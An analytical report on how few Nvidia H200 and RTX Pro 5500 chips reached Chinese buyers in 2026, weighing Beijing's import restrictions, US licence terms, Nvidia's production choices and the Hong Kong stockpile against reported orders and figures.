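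Even 60,000 chips is more than the 30,000 to 50,000 that Reuters' report seems to place in the mainland. Several tens of thousands of chips probably went to Hong Kong, which is the most likely explanation for the difference. A company normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, which can happen in a Hong Kong warehouse, and Nvidia's annual reports group Hong Kong with mainland China. Beijing had also told buyers to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland.

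In August, Nvidia forecast total revenue of about $108.0 billion for the quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion, and Hopper sales to China made up nearly a third of the $7.8 billion difference.

### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

Reuters' 6 November report also gave a much larger figure, citing two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. At $27,000 each, those chips would be worth $16.2 billion, but Nvidia's H200 sales to China over the two quarters to October were at most $3.3 billion. That would be $5,500 per chip even if every chip sold was in the stockpile. Reuters repeated the 600,000 figure on 18 November, in the same article as Nvidia's $2.4 billion figure, without commenting on the gap.

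Nvidia might still own the chips, in which case they would not yet appear in its revenue. Its gross margin is about 75%, so a chip that sells for $27,000 would cost about $6,750 to make. At that rate, 600,000 chips would cost about $4 billion, which could easily be part of the $31.6 billion of inventory Nvidia held at the end of July. It reportedly had 700,000 H200s on hand in December 2025.

But it is hard to see how so many licensed chips could have reached Hong Kong. Kessler had called shipments trivial on 14 July, so nearly all of them would have had to pass through the United States in less than four months. The 25% duty on them would have come to about $4 billion if importers declared them at $27,000 each, and someone would have had to pay it before knowing whether Beijing would let the chips in. Together with the chips that Nvidia had already sold, they would also have used up nearly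 all of a 750,000-chip allowance. The House committee's records, by contrast, list the licensed chips as approved but not shipped. (Those records cannot be fully up to date either, given Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales.)

Reuters' sources may have counted chips that customers had ordered or reserved but that were not yet in Hong Kong, or chips that had arrived there without a licence. The figure may also be wrong. Until someone reconciles it with Nvidia's accounts, it should not be added to the number of chips delivered. Reuters' other finding, that Beijing had yet to approve large-volume imports, does not depend on this figure.

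### Nvidia stops shipping the H200

On the same 17 November call, Kress said "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China", according to AsiaOne's transcription. She also said the company's forecast included no such products. Bloomberg's account, which Deccan Chronicle published as *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), also reports both points.

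Nvidia again left China out of its forecast in November, when it projected revenue of about $130.0 billion for the quarter to January, according to the press release in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. The new information was that shipments to China had already stopped. The forecast alone would have meant little, because Nvidia had also left China out in August and then sold $2.4 billion of chips there.

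Kress was describing the present, but some outlets made the halt sound more like a decision about the future. CBS News' headline, *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, uses the future tense, and a caption in the Chinese business outlet Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) translates as "Nvidia will no longer ship". Kress did not say whether the halt was permanent, and the published accounts of the call do not indicate when the last chips left.

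Kress gave no reason for the halt either. She had become interim chief executive only the week before, when Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months to be allowed to sell the H200 in China, resigned. CBS News reported that Nvidia's sales to China had come under greater scrutiny because of Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, which AsiaOne described as an allegation. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, came closest to an explanation, saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle.

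That remark could refer to pressure from Washington or from Beijing. The timing suggests Washington, since the announcement came within days of Huang's departure. But Beijing was still refusing large imports, which would have given Nvidia a commercial reason to stop even if Huang had stayed. Both explanations could be true, and Nvidia's public statements don't favour either.

The halt does not cancel the American licences, which normally last four years. If ten firms could buy 75,000 chips each, the licences still allowed sales of more than 600,000 chips at the end of October. Nvidia could resume shipping under those licences unless they had expired or BIS had revoked them.

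Until then, licence holders cannot make Nvidia sell to them. They may still be able to buy from a licensed distributor with chips in stock, and Beijing could let the chips already in Hong Kong into the mainland.

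## Why did so few H200 chips arrive?

Few H200s arrived mainly because Beijing did not let them in. The evidence for this is strong from the spring of 2026 onwards, but weaker for about the first eleven weeks after Trump's announcement in December 2025. The American side was not ready to ship then either, and either government's delays alone would have prevented deliveries.

| Period | American side | Chinese side |
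|---|---|---|
| 8 December to 14 January | Presumption of denial still in force | Requests to stop ordering, then a customs block |
| 15 January to late February | New rule in force, licence terms in dispute | Conditional approvals, conditions unsettled |
| Late February to mid-May | Licences for "small amounts", then for about ten firms | Orders allowed in March, later guidance against buying |
| Mid-May to October | Licences for 75,000 or 100,000 chips per firm | About 10,000 chips per firm let into the mainland |

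The conditions that Washington attached to the sales, Nvidia's decision to move factory capacity to newer chips, or a loss of interest among the buyers could also explain the low deliveries. Any of these explanations would have to account for both the months with no deliveries and the small batches that arrived in the summer.

### Beijing's restrictions

The best evidence that Beijing restricted the shipments is that Washington allowed each licensed buyer at least 75,000 chips, but the companies known to have received H200s in the mainland got about 10,000 each. ByteDance and Tencent have different needs, so they are unlikely to have chosen the same small number independently. An official quota would explain it. According to AsiaOne, Reuters' sources said in November that Beijing was still withholding approval for large imports even though technology firms wanted the chips.

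The evidence suggests that China's government held up the chips during the months with no deliveries. Customs blocked them in January, and guidance in the spring discouraged companies from buying them. On 22 April, Lutnick told senators that the central government was blocking purchases to keep investment flowing to China's own industry, according to The Standard. Lutnick had an interest in blaming Beijing, but Nvidia was also warning its investors that China might not allow any imports.

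Beijing conditionally approved more than 400,000 chips in January and seems to have let companies place orders in March. It could have refused if it was determined to keep the H200 out, so the approvals suggest that officials were undecided for much of the period. Reuters' report in May of growing pressure within Beijing to block the purchases or vet them more strictly fits that reading. Beijing may still be responsible for the delay, because none of these approvals is known to have brought any chips into China.

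Beijing's reasons for holding the chips back are harder to show than the fact that it did. Lutnick said it wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Approves NVIDIA H200 Sales to 10 Chinese Firms* (2026), which summarises Reuters' May report, gives the same motive but also cites a wider effort to find and reduce dependence on foreign technology. Two regulations on supply-chain security, recently issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, had set off that effort.

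The preference for Hong Kong suggests that officials were worried about American hardware inside mainland data centres, not only about protecting Chinese chipmakers. An H200 in Hong Kong can train the same model for the same company as one in Shenzhen, so it takes just as much business away from Huawei. Officials could also have preferred Hong Kong to protect chipmakers if they were counting on the shortage of space there to limit the number of chips. Both motives probably played a part.

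### The American conditions

Washington's part in the delay is clearest in the first weeks of 2026. On 10 February, Lutnick told a hearing that his department had worked out the "very detailed" licence terms with the State Department and that Nvidia "must live with" them (BNN Bloomberg, *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*, 2026). The next day, Lahiri (2026) noted in *Lutnick Signals No Wiggle Room For Nvidia On China Chip Controls* that Nvidia had reportedly not yet agreed to conditions meant to keep the chips away from China's military.

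Nvidia said in late February that it had US licences to ship "small amounts" of the H200. Even if Beijing had allowed imports in January, few chips could legally have reached China before March. The delays may have continued after that. Reuters' sources said in April that disagreements over terms in both countries had held up shipments. In early May, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026) pointed readers to a Bloomberg story about a "bureaucratic bottleneck" in Trump's push to export AI chips, though that story's headline does not single out the H200.

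This explanation no longer works by the spring. Lutnick said at the April hearing that his department had already licensed exports of the chip, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Chris Coons. By mid-May about ten Chinese firms had clearance, as did the distributors Lenovo and Foxconn, which gave buyers a second way to order, but no chips had arrived. In the quarter to October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China with the duty and the laboratory tests still in place. Washington may have raised the limit per buyer by then, but it is not known to have relaxed any other condition. Since the remaining conditions allowed sales on that scale in the autumn, they can't have made sales impossible in May.

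Some evidence also suggests that the buyer checks were not very strict. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the Commerce Department cleared New Matrix, a Beijing firm, to assemble H200 servers. New Matrix had an empty office and ties to Wise Road, a company on a US blacklist. This one case is weak evidence of how officials treated Alibaba or Tencent, and a check can be slow without being thorough. But it does suggest that Washington was not turning away every doubtful customer.

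The 25% charge probably did not deter buyers by raising the price. Even if Nvidia had passed on the full charge, a legal chip would have cost $33,750, compared with nearly $40,000 per chip for servers sold in mainland China in late 2025.

The charge also forced the chips to travel through the United States. TrendForce reported fears in Beijing that the extra handling could create security risks, presumably because someone could tamper with the chips on the way. The American terms may well have helped to spoil the deals by giving opponents in Beijing another argument, but it is unknown how much that argument influenced the officials who decided.

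### Nvidia's production decisions

Nvidia changed its production plans twice in March. On 5 March the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people, that the company had stopped making H200s for China. Nvidia had moved that capacity at TSMC to Vera Rubin, its next generation of hardware, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*. Twelve days later Huang said that Nvidia had purchase orders from China and was restarting production. "Our supply chain is getting fired up," he told reporters, according to Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026). He added that the outlook had been different a couple of weeks earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026).

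The dates fit a supply explanation. An advanced chip takes several months to make and package, so chips started in March would have been ready in the summer, when the first H200s reached China.

But Nvidia didn't need new chips to make those deliveries. It reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in December. Two weeks after Trump's announcement it was reportedly preparing 82,000 AI chips, according to 3DTested, a hardware news site. In August it was still holding around 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware. The 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent had received by then equal 4% of that stock. (Reuters' figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong may describe much the same stock, in which case its sources were probably wrong about where all of it was.)

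The order of events also suggests that the delay caused the halt. Nvidia stopped production about twelve weeks after Trump's announcement, before it had delivered any chips. Asia Times, summarising the *Financial Times*, wrote that the company had decided it could not stay in regulatory limbo between the two countries. Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026) linked the decision to Washington's controls and Beijing's restrictions on purchases.

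Supply did not limit H200 imports, which never came close to exhausting Nvidia's stock. It would have mattered if Beijing had opened the border fully. Chinese firms had ordered more than two million H200s, nearly three times what Nvidia had in stock, and Nvidia would have needed a great deal of TSMC's capacity to make the rest. Many buyers would have waited for chips even with all the necessary permissions.

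Nvidia's decision in November to stop shipping the H200 came too late to explain why so few arrived. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the US government issued new export rules the day before the announcement, and that Nvidia presented a new board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk the same day. Both details make it somewhat more likely that Nvidia stopped out of caution toward the US government.

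### Did the buyers lose interest?

Some evidence points to weak demand from Chinese buyers. Chinese firms pulled back from their orders in the spring, and Trump said in May that the Chinese "chose not to" take the chip. TrendForce noted that companies such as DeepSeek were increasingly highlighting their use of Chinese hardware, including Huawei's. Buyers also clearly valued newer chips. In October, a server with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US controls bar from China, cost more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) on the unofficial market, over three times as much as one with H200s. A company might reasonably have delayed buying H200s in the hope that Washington would allow a better chip.

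The companies pulled back after guidance from Beijing. A firm that depends on the government's goodwill will drop an order when officials ask it to, and may praise Huawei's chips in public, even if it wants Nvidia's. Lutnick, who was blaming Beijing at the time, also distinguished the companies' wishes from the government's. "My understanding is their cloud companies want to buy these chips," he told Coons, according to Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*.

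Orders and prices support his view. Buyers' early orders came to more than $50 billion, by the count of the news site Forkast. That figure may overstate demand if buyers could cancel, but the unofficial price of an H200 server also tripled in the year to October, which doesn't usually happen when buyers have lost interest. According to AsiaOne's account of the Reuters report, demand lasted because Chinese alternatives had yet to match some of the H200's capabilities and the chip was useful for training models, particularly with Nvidia's software.

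Waiting for the RTX Pro 5500 doesn't explain the gap either. Nvidia introduced that card in September, after the months without deliveries and the arrival of the first H200 batches, and it is weaker for training. Loss of interest is the weakest of the four explanations. It might account for a few cancelled orders, but companies that no longer wanted the H200 would not have struggled to find room for it in Hong Kong.

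### How each side assigned the blame

The American explanation changed within ten weeks. In February, Lutnick said that Nvidia must live with the licence terms, treating them as the unresolved issue and leaving the company to accept them. By 22 April the licences existed, and he blamed the whole delay on the Chinese government. The change fits the known dates, so it may not have been an excuse, but neither explanation blamed his own department.

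Nvidia needed the goodwill of both governments and never plainly blamed either. Huang's public complaints were mostly about American policy. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. The company told investors that it did not know whether China would let the chips in, which hinted that Beijing was responsible without saying so.

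Chinese officials have said very little about their motives, which are known only through anonymous sources and the Americans. The industry ministry and the planning commission did not respond when Reuters asked about the chips in Hong Kong. If officials in Beijing did explain their reasons, they might blame the US terms, particularly the routing through the United States.

### Why Hong Kong was a poor substitute

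In August, Beijing told companies they could keep H200s in Hong Kong, which gave them access to more chips than it would allow into the mainland. The permission was less useful than it sounds, because companies need a data centre with enough power to run the chips.

The rest of the server nearly doubles the power needed per chip. Nvidia lists its own eight-chip H200 server at a maximum of about 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a company with 100,000 chips would need about 128 megawatts before cooling, more than a fifth of Hong Kong's data-centre capacity. Other customers presumably use most of that capacity already. The 600,000 chips in Reuters' report would need about 765 megawatts, more than Hong Kong's entire capacity.

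Even a building with spare power may not suit these servers. Many older data centres supply less than 10 kilowatts to each rack, the cabinet that holds the equipment, so a single H200 server could use all of a rack's power. Operators can rebuild a site for denser equipment or build a new one, but that takes time, and by August the chip's design was nearly three years old.

Chinese data law is a further obstacle because it treats the transfer of personal information from the mainland to Hong Kong as an export. A company that wanted to train a model in Hong Kong on its mainland users' data might need official clearance first. This requirement would matter less if Beijing enforced its plan to limit the H200 to public data. A company that later wanted to move its chips to the mainland would also need the import permission that Beijing was withholding.

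The Hong Kong arrangement may also have caused trouble with Washington, but this is less certain. BIS has reportedly been examining whether the arrangement fits the terms of the licences, but this is unconfirmed. Neither Reuters' report on the Hong Kong stockpile nor its later report on the end of shipments, republished by the Lebanese news site Ya Libnan, mentions an examination.

American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so sending a chip there instead of Beijing does not change the country of destination. But under the January rule, an applicant has to describe the physical security of the site that will house the chips. If a company named a mainland data centre and then put its H200s in Hong Kong, the description would no longer be accurate, and the exporter would probably need BIS to agree to the new site.

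## What did China's industry ministry tell companies about the RTX Pro 5500?

In September 2026 China's industry ministry asked several companies how many RTX Pro 5500s they planned to buy and how they would use them, and told some of them that the government intended to approve the purchases. The Information reported this on 27 September, citing two people familiar with the matter. The card apparently needs no American licence, so the main government approval still needed was Beijing's.

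### What the ministry asked and what it promised

In *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*, Liu tied the ministry's move to Chinese AI firms' struggle to find enough computing power to run their chatbots and agents.

Most readers saw Reuters' summary, in AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). It names ByteDance and Alibaba among the companies the ministry questioned. But it says only that "some Chinese companies" heard about the intention to approve, so the ministry may have questioned one or both without telling them this. The summary does not mention Tencent, which later also ordered the card.

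The coverage also varies in how firmly it presents the message. The headlines say China is "weighing" the purchases, the opening sentence says the government has signalled that it "could allow" them, and further down the ministry tells companies that the government intends to approve them. Even this last version, the firmest, describes an intention rather than an approval. The headline of 香港商報's (Hong Kong Commercial Daily) *AI晶片及GPU股下跌 傳内地批准科企採購英偉達先進晶片* (2026) says the mainland has reportedly approved the purchases, but the article describes only an intention to do so.

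Reuters' summary does not specify when the approval was given, how applicants would be chosen or how many cards were permitted. Nothing in it suggests that any company had the promise in writing. It also does not specify whether the cards could go to data centres on the mainland, which was the main obstacle for the H200.

The summary also doesn't mention any other part of the government. In August the planning commission was approving H200 purchases one by one, and in 2025 the internet regulator told companies to stop ordering a very similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D. If either body disagreed with the industry ministry in September, the ministry's intention might not have been enough.

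### How good the evidence is

Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to its questions, and it could not immediately reach the Chinese government. The Next Web also said it had not verified the story, in an article that ChinaTechNews republished as *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). Dozens of outlets may have carried the news, but if they all relied on The Information, the only evidence is still what its two sources said.

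An Nvidia spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied anything, but told Reuters that American firms were being held back by "outdated US export controls", which cover gaming products nearly five years old, and by "China's own limits on US imports". The second phrase suggests that Nvidia still regarded Beijing's restrictions as in force on 28 September. The company complained about outdated controls again in October, according to Stan.

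The report is still fairly credible because The Information has a good record on this subject. Liu broke the news of the emergency meetings in December 2025. The site's July report of a plan to let in some H200s also relied on two sources, and it had proved right by August.

The companies' later orders support the same conclusion, though less strongly. By 20 October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million cards, Reuters reported. Large companies that depend on Beijing's goodwill would probably not have ordered so many if officials had warned them against it. But Chinese firms also rushed to order the H200 in December 2025, weeks before customs blocked it. Orders are better evidence that companies want a chip and hope to get it than of what officials have said.

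The closest thing to public confirmation from a buyer came from Tansun Technology, a smaller company listed in Shenzhen. It disclosed on 13 October that it had agreed to buy 20,000 of the cards, according to 권 (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24. Tansun warned investors that short supply and foreign technology controls could delay or shrink the delivery. 권's summary of the warning does not mention Chinese import permission. Tansun may have thought it had this permission or would get it, or it may have hesitated to list its own government among the risks.

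### The terms on offer

Press reports in late September said ByteDance was considering buying about 1 million cards at 85,000 to 90,000 yuan each (roughly $12,800 to $13,500). They also said that orders were due by 30 September and that Nvidia planned to supply China with about 500,000 cards a quarter, starting in late December.

At those prices, 1 million cards would cost ByteDance about $13 billion. That is nearly five times the $2.7 billion it would have paid, at $27,000 each, for 100,000 H200s, the highest reported limit on its American licence. The million RTX cards would draw up to 600 megawatts, more than Hong Kong's data-centre capacity, so Beijing could not have sent most of them there, as it did with the H200.

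In October, two of Reuters' sources put the price slightly lower, at about $11,400 per card, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达从字节、阿里和腾讯获得价值350亿美元芯片订单* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix. Adding China's 13% value-added tax gives about $12,900, or 86,000 yuan, so the two prices are probably for the same offer, with and without tax.

The deadline fell three days after The Information's report, so companies probably had to decide on their orders before they had final permission. They also had a reason to order more than they needed if they expected to receive only a fraction of their orders. ByteDance's 1 million cards would have used up all of China's planned supply for the first six months, so the figure is a better guide to its ambitions than to its needs. The supply plan soon looked optimistic too, as Tom's Hardware later reported in a headline that Nvidia could deliver 1% of China's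 orders.

### Eight cards in one server

The Chinese buyers planned to put eight cards in each server. Nvidia sells the RTX Pro 5500 as a workstation card, but its design makes such servers fairly easy to build. It comes with air or liquid cooling and in a form suited to racks, according to *2300多亿抢工作站显卡，大厂等它来救急* (2026), a commentary on Phoenix (凤凰网). The commentary concluded that a card needing up to 600 watts could realistically only be going to corporate server rooms.

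The table compares eight of the cards with eight H200s. It uses the September price for the card and $27,000 for the H200, and leaves out the cost of the rest of the server.

| | Eight RTX Pro 5500s | Eight H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 672 GB | 1,128 GB |
| Combined memory bandwidth | 11,184 GB/s | 38,400 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 4.8 kilowatts | 5.6 kilowatts |
| Price | $102,000 to $108,000 | $216,000 |

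At these prices, the H200 is the better buy for inference, with about two-thirds more memory bandwidth per dollar. But few Chinese companies could buy H200s at that price. In October, a server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 on the unofficial market. Compared with that, the RTX Pro 5500 offers about two and a half times as much bandwidth per dollar, or somewhat less once the buyer has paid for the rest of the server. Much of the RTX Pro 5500's appeal in China therefore comes from the restrictions on the H200.

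An eight-card server works best with models small enough to fit on one card. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 GB and leaves 14 GB for the text it is processing. Each card can then hold its own copy and serve different users, so the slow links between cards hardly matter. According to Phoenix's October article, an operator can also split a card into two independent halves of 42 GB, which is useful for smaller models.

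Larger models are harder to run this way. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, they would fill almost all of the server's 672 GB and leave too little memory to run the model. At 4 bits they take up only about 336 GB, but the model may lose some accuracy. The operator then has to spread the model across the cards. If each card holds a slice of every layer, the cards must exchange results at each of V3's 61 layers for every piece of text the model produces. This works, but each user waits longer for an answer than on a server with NVLink.

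Training puts more strain on the links, especially for large models. After each training step, the cards have to combine their corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, those corrections take up 14 GB at 16 bits each. Moving them takes at least 0.11 seconds through a PCI Express slot and 0.016 seconds over NVLink. A step can last many seconds, so a small model loses little time. A very large model has to be spread over many servers that exchange data throughout each step, so the delays add up.

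Tests by Chinese companies seem to support this. On 2 December The Information reported that ByteDance and others had linked large numbers of the cards and found that they could pre-train small models, according to 정 (2026), in *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*. (Pre-training is the first stage of training and needs the most computing power.) The linked cards use more electricity and cost more to run than data-centre chips. The September coverage presented the card mainly as a product for inference, which slightly understated what it can do.

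### Why Beijing might want the card now

The signal is hard to reconcile with officials' plan for the H200 two months earlier. That July plan reserved inference for Chinese processors, but buyers wanted the RTX Pro 5500 mainly for inference. Approving the card would let Nvidia into that part of the market.

A shortage of Chinese chips most likely explains the ministry's support. Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that the company was limiting sales abroad because it could hardly meet Chinese demand for AI chips, as 정 reports. A foreign card takes little business from a manufacturer that already sells everything it can make. The News International similarly interpreted the signal as an easing of import limits because demand had exceeded what suppliers such as Huawei could provide. If so, the ministry's support might last only until domestic production caught up.

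The report also came within days of a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in late September. According to The News International, the two countries agreed on $30 billion of tariff cuts and a dialogue on AI. Neither is a decision about chip sales, and China Economic Review's *STOCK MARKET REVIEW* (2026) reported no breakthrough on the wider technology disputes. Official accounts of the presidents' talks are little help in understanding chip policy anyway, as Trump's contradictory remarks about the H200 in May showed.

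Beijing may have meant the signal as a friendly gesture, but the 30 September deadline for orders explains the timing at least as well. If the ministry wanted Chinese companies to get some of the first cards, it had to tell them something before then. Beijing also did not need a deal with Trump to allow in a card that apparently required no American licence.

### What happened to chip shares on 28 September

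Shares in Chinese chip companies fell sharply on Monday 28 September, the first trading day after the report. By early afternoon in Hong Kong, Iluvatar CoreX was down 10.3% and Biren 8.17%, according to 香港商報. Both companies design AI processors that compete with Nvidia's, so investors had a reason to sell. The newspaper's headline mentioned both the losses and the news from the ministry.

But much of the market fell that day. The STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, closed down 4.06%, and the CSI 300, which covers large mainland companies, lost 2.22%. China Economic Review attributed the sell-off to the disappointing summit and to rising bond yields around the world, without mentioning Nvidia. Only Hong Kong gained, with the Hang Seng Index up 0.54%. Some coverage incorrectly reported that the broader Chinese market rose, which would have made the drop in chip shares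 look like a direct response to the report.

Chip companies that do not compete with Nvidia provide a rough way to separate the two effects. GigaDevice, which makes memory chips, was down 6.29% in Hong Kong. Innoscience, which makes chips that control electric power, was down 4.7%, and Montage, which makes chips that connect memory to processors, was down 3.66%. Iluvatar and Biren fell about two to seven percentage points more than these three. The report may well explain that difference, though Iluvatar had also fallen on the previous trading day, before The Information published it.

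Nvidia's shares were up 1.68% during morning trading in New York, while the Philadelphia index of chip companies was down 3% and AMD was down 5.09%, according to *美股芯片股多数走低 Arm跌近10% 费城半导体指数跌3%* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese paper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻). The report from China is a plausible reason for the gap, though a single morning's prices cannot establish it. In July, Nvidia's shares had risen 1% after the report that Beijing would admit some H200s, according to The Standard's *China plans to let top AI firms buy limited Nvidia H200 chips*.

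Some Chinese commentators treated the matter as settled. The October commentary on 凤凰网 (Phoenix) mentioned the ministry's stated intention and concluded that the purchases "obviously" complied with domestic rules. That goes further than the evidence, because the ministry had only said what it planned to decide, and the commentary cited no later permission.

### How the wording compares with the H200 approvals

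Officials had asked companies about quantities at each earlier stage of the H200 case, always before giving final permission to import.

| Date | Chip | What officials wanted to know | What they reportedly said about permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | H200 | How much demand each company had | No decision yet |
| January 2026 | H200 | Specifics of an order, such as quantity | Approved in principle |
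| July 2026 | H200 | How many chips, and why | Permission might come soon |
| September 2026 | RTX Pro 5500 | How many cards, and what for | The government intended to approve |

In September the ministry described a decision that it had yet to make. If its words are taken literally, companies hoping to buy the RTX Pro 5500 did not have even the in-principle approval that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had in January, which did not allow any imports.

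July is the closer match. Newsquawk's *China reportedly plans to allow some of their biggest AI companies* said then that companies had to tell the government how many chips they needed and why, which is nearly what the ministry asked about the RTX Pro 5500. "Intends to approve" is a little firmer than The Standard's wording in July, which was that companies had heard they "may soon receive permission". But these are journalists' summaries of what anonymous people remembered officials saying, so small differences in wording may mean nothing.

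Asking companies how many cards they want commits officials to very little and helps them set a quota. In July, officials were considering approving less than half of the H200s that companies had requested. ByteDance could request 1 million cards on its form in September, and the ministry could still approve far fewer.

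## Has the ministry's signal led to deliveries of the RTX Pro 5500?

By early December 2026, no Chinese company had reported a commercial delivery of the RTX Pro 5500, and Beijing had not publicly confirmed that anyone could import it. Nvidia had told customers to expect only early samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027, so the cards were not late. But the expected supply had fallen sharply since September, when the industry ministry told companies it intended to approve their purchases. Chinese customers had ordered more than 6 million cards, and by November they could expect about 1% of them over the next few months.

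Chinese companies may already have some of the cards. The Information reported on 2 December that ByteDance and others had tested large numbers of them linked together. They may have used early samples or bought cards on the open market, where the price was $17,999 in November, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. They may also have run the tests outside mainland China. The tests therefore do not prove that Nvidia had begun to fill the large orders or that Beijing had approved them.

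### More than 6 million orders

On 20 October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million cards at about $11,400 each. According to Stan, two of Reuters' sources put total orders from China at more than 6 million. Six million cards at that price would cost about $68.4 billion, compared with Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October.

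Tom's Hardware wrote that the three companies had spent over $35 billion on their orders, but they may not have paid that money. Nvidia had told customers that it could not guarantee to fill the orders. It is not publicly known whether the buyers paid deposits, and if they can cancel for free, they lose nothing by ordering more cards than they need.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported slightly higher figures of about $70 billion in orders at $11,000 per card, which works out to nearly 6.4 million cards. Orders may have grown in the meantime, or the difference may come from rounding.

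The companies could not have put 6 million cards to use quickly. At 600 watts each, the cards would draw 3,600 megawatts, about six times Hong Kong's data-centre capacity, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. Electricity is easier to get on the mainland, but data centres on that scale still take time to build.

### How the expected supply shrank

| Reported in 2026 | Cards expected for China | Timing |
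|---|---|---|
| Late September, press reports | About 500,000 a quarter | From late December |
| 20 October, Reuters | 5% to 10% of orders, or 300,000 to 600,000 if this applies to all 6 million | Samples in December, commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027 |
| 4 November, Bloomberg | "Some tens of thousands", about 1% of orders | Over the next few months |

One percent of 6 million is 60,000 cards, which would cost about $684 million. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) puts the period at four months, which would end in early March 2027. This is a steep cut from September's plan, which would have brought in 500,000 cards in a single quarter. The cut is a little less steep when measured over the delivery period alone, because commercial deliveries were not due to start before January. If nearly all of the 60,000 cards arrive in January and February, the rate would be 90,000 a quarter,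 or 18% of the September plan.

The October and November figures are compatible at that rate. Four quarters at 90,000 cards each would total 360,000, or 6% of the orders, which is within the 5% to 10% range that one of Reuters' sources gave. Bloomberg's sources were describing the first few months, and the October source may have meant all of 2027.

The September plan is harder to reconcile with the later reports. It implied 2 million cards a year for China, but another of Reuters' sources said that Nvidia could make no more than 3 million in 2027 for the whole world. That would leave at most 1 million for all other countries. Nvidia may have cut its production plans in the autumn, or the September figure may never have been realistic.

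The percentages also exaggerate the shortage, because companies that expect rationing order more than they need. A company that needs 100,000 cards and expects to receive a tenth of whatever it orders has a reason to order a million. If all its rivals do the same, total orders rise tenfold while Nvidia's output stays the same, so the share of orders that Nvidia can fill drops from 10% to 1%, though no company is worse off. Nvidia's warning in October may have encouraged buyers to order more.

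It is therefore better to look at the number of cards. For inference, the work most of the cards are meant for, memory bandwidth is a reasonable basis for comparison. By that measure 60,000 RTX Pro 5500s are worth about 17,500 H200s, slightly less than the 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received by August. So even if everything goes to plan, the first few months of deliveries will add less inference capacity than those H200s did. (The *Financial Times* placed the H200s in mainland China, but according to *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips*, the two companies had instructions to keep the first shipments in Hong Kong.)

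### Why Nvidia planned so few

Reuters' sources said that Chinese demand far exceeded the production Nvidia had planned. Nvidia was unlikely to build millions of RTX Pro 5500s before it had orders for them, because Chinese firms had shown little interest in the similar RTX Pro 6000D a year earlier. Stan attributes that lack of interest to their hope, since faded, that Washington would allow stronger chips. The internet regulator had also told companies to stop ordering the 6000D, which probably reduced demand further.

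It can't catch up quickly either. A chip started in October, when the size of the orders became clear, would probably not be ready until early 2027. Two of Reuters' sources expected Nvidia to give much of its capacity at TSMC to Rubin, its next data-centre platform, from 2027 onwards. (TSMC declined to comment.)

Nvidia could get some of the processors by making fewer gaming cards. The RTX 5090 uses the same processor as the RTX Pro 5500 and launched at $1,999, so Nvidia would probably earn far more per processor from the workstation card, even at the Chinese price. But memory could also limit production, because the RTX Pro 5500 has 84 GB and the RTX 5090 has 32 GB. Three million of the workstation cards would need as much memory as nearly 8 million RTX 5090s.

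The price also gives Nvidia little reason to put Chinese buyers first. They agreed to pay about 37% less than the $17,999 price TechRadar reported. Large customers elsewhere presumably get discounts too, so Nvidia may not earn less per card in China, but there is no sign that it earns more.

### Has Beijing issued import permission?

No formal permission to import the RTX Pro 5500 has become public. This is weak evidence that none exists, because Beijing never announced its H200 decisions either, and they became known only through unnamed sources. Nor have any reports emerged of an instruction to stop ordering the card. According to the accounts from October and November, the shortage is due to Nvidia's production, not to Beijing.

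The size of the orders suggests that the buyers expect permission, but the rush to order H200s in December 2025 showed that large orders do not prove this. A place in the queue may also have cost the buyers little.

Nvidia's shortage makes it harder to tell what Beijing has decided. If only 60,000 cards are available by March, officials can let all of them in without deciding how many they would accept in total. A slow start to deliveries would therefore not show whether Beijing had set a quota.

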